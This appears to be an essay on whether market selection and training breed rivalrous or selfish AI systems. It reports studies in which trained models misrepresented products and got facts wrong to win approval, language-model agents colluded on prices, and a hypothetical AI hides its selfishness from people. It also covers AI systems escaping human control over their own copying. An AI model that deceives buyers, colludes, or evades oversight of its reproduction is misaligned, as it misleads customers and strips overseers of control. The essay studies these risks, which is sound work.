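El and Zou also checked for populist language in the election task and for encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media. Across both training methods and all the checks, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. One trained model wrote that a watch case was silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

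Some of the changes are small. With the simpler method, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. If it wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, that is a rise from about 9 pitches to about 15. Its win rate hardly changed, so the extra misrepresentation did not help it win.

The models learned to write what audiences chose, which did not require wanting to beat anyone. A model did not see the rival message while writing its own. The second method showed it both messages, but only so that it could predict the audience's thoughts. El and Zou also had no comparison group of models trained on ratings of single messages, which might have learned to exaggerate just as much. Their results therefore suggest that the models learned a surface habit of saying what wins approval, and give little evidence of a comparative drive.

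Competition of this kind could still go on without limit. If two companies keep retraining their models to beat each other's latest sales pitches, each improvement raises the standard for the other. No number of customers would then be enough to end the competition, even though neither model had a motive to be ahead.

### Whether markets breed selfish machines

Training changes one model at a time, but developers and customers also choose between models, copying some and dropping others. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that this amounts to natural selection. Selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread more than others. He expects AI systems to meet all three conditions.

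Hendrycks thinks competition will favour systems with weak restraints. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option open to an agent that must never break the law, plus a few more. It should do better on average, so more companies will copy it. AI generations might also take only minutes, so such traits could spread quickly. He concludes that the most influential systems will probably be selfish.

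Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. An agent can behave this way without wanting to be first. A computer virus, for example, can spread to a million machines without comparing itself with other viruses. Even if Hendrycks is right, selection for this kind of selfishness would not be enough to give machines a comparative drive.

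In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that his three conditions are too easy to meet. Dog breeding meets them, yet it has produced many meek, obedient breeds, because breeders did not let aggressive dogs reproduce. They think AI development is more like domestication than like evolution in the wild. Engineers make large, planned changes rather than relying on small random ones, and companies borrow ideas from rival products, so lines of descent mix. Most importantly, people decide which systems to copy, so GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

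Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have bred some dogs to fight, and that an army might select AI systems for being lethal. Domestication can likewise remove a comparative drive or create one, depending on what the buyers want. A firm that wanted a ruthless bidder at auctions, for example, might keep choosing the agent most averse to losing.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that buyers want useful systems, which favours submissive or even sycophantic ones. That fits the habit El and Zou's models learned. Such an agent might tell a customer anything, but it would not want to outdo the customer.

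Hendrycks's best answer is that buyers don't fully control what they get, because competition can lead to results that nobody chose. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive markets because of regulation and, in aviation, because passengers cared about safety. They admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and engineers understand less about how it works. But breeders got useful results for centuries without understanding genetics, although some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

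A clever system might also hide its selfishness after noticing that people reject selfish agents. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would already have to be selfish, so the argument assumes its conclusion. Imitation weakens this reply, because a model could pick up a little rivalry from human writing before selection begins, and selection would not have to create it.

### When selection would favour rivalry

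In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran selection on language models directly. Each market had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their written instructions. For 25 rounds, the agents solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. They began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose instructions they reworded from those of one of the five most profitable agents.

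One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Another had no fines but charged agents 1 unit for each token (a short chunk of text) they wrote. At the starting average of 309 tokens per answer, an agent would lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth. Average length fell to 160 tokens, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because the agents no longer worked through the problems. Their instructions now contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". When the researchers removed and copied agents at random, accuracy rose to 67%, so rewording the instructions may itself have improved accuracy somewhat.

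Selection in these markets was comparative, since only the top five agents had descendants. But it could not have rewarded a comparative drive, because the agents never learned how the others were doing, or even that they were in a market. Instead, accuracy spread in one market and brevity in the other.

In the market that charged for text, accuracy collapsed even though the market did not price it, because accurate agents tend to write more. Rivalry could spread in the same way if rivalrous agents also tended to have a trait buyers wanted, such as persistence. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test this, and competition can also favour cooperation. They cite an experiment by Tian in which a program advising two language-model agents led them to collude on prices. Agents that cared only about being ahead of each other would have gained nothing by raising both their profits.

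Selection would favour rivalry directly only if agents could affect each other and harming a rival were worth the cost. Suppose two agents earn 100 and 110, and only the richer one is copied. If the poorer agent spends 10 to make its rival lose 30, it ends up with 90 and its rival with 80, so the poorer agent is copied instead. In a market of a thousand agents where the richest quarter are copied, harming one rival would move an agent up by one place at most, while spending 10 might move it down several. Selection therefore favours harming rivals mainly when agents have few of them.

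Even then, selection would favour such agents only if winning led to more copies. As long as people decide what to copy, they can refuse to copy a saboteur. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from the environment. They are much more worried than Boudry and Friederich, and a press release from their research centre, HUN-REN, calls for absolute human control over the reproduction of AI systems. But Boudry and Friederich agree that systems which copied themselves without supervision, or "went feral", could evolve to seek dominance. The two groups disagree mainly about how likely people are to lose control.

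AI systems might also design their own successors. Boudry and Friederich think such systems would plan their evolution, so selection still wouldn't be blind. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) also predicts that this kind of evolution would differ radically from biological evolution. But even with planning, an agent that already wanted to stay ahead of its rivals might deliberately build that wish into its successors.

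Selection outside human control need not favour pure selfishness either. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI systems that can spend resources on serving people or on copying themselves, and finds that a mixture of the two can grow faster in the long run than either alone. Neither behaviour in the model requires an agent to care about its rank.

Selection among today's AI systems therefore favors neither a lasting comparative drive nor a general habit of rivalry, except where buyers choose agents for being competitive. A lasting drive would be more likely if agents controlled their own copying, could see how their rivals were doing, and had few enough rivals to benefit from harming one.
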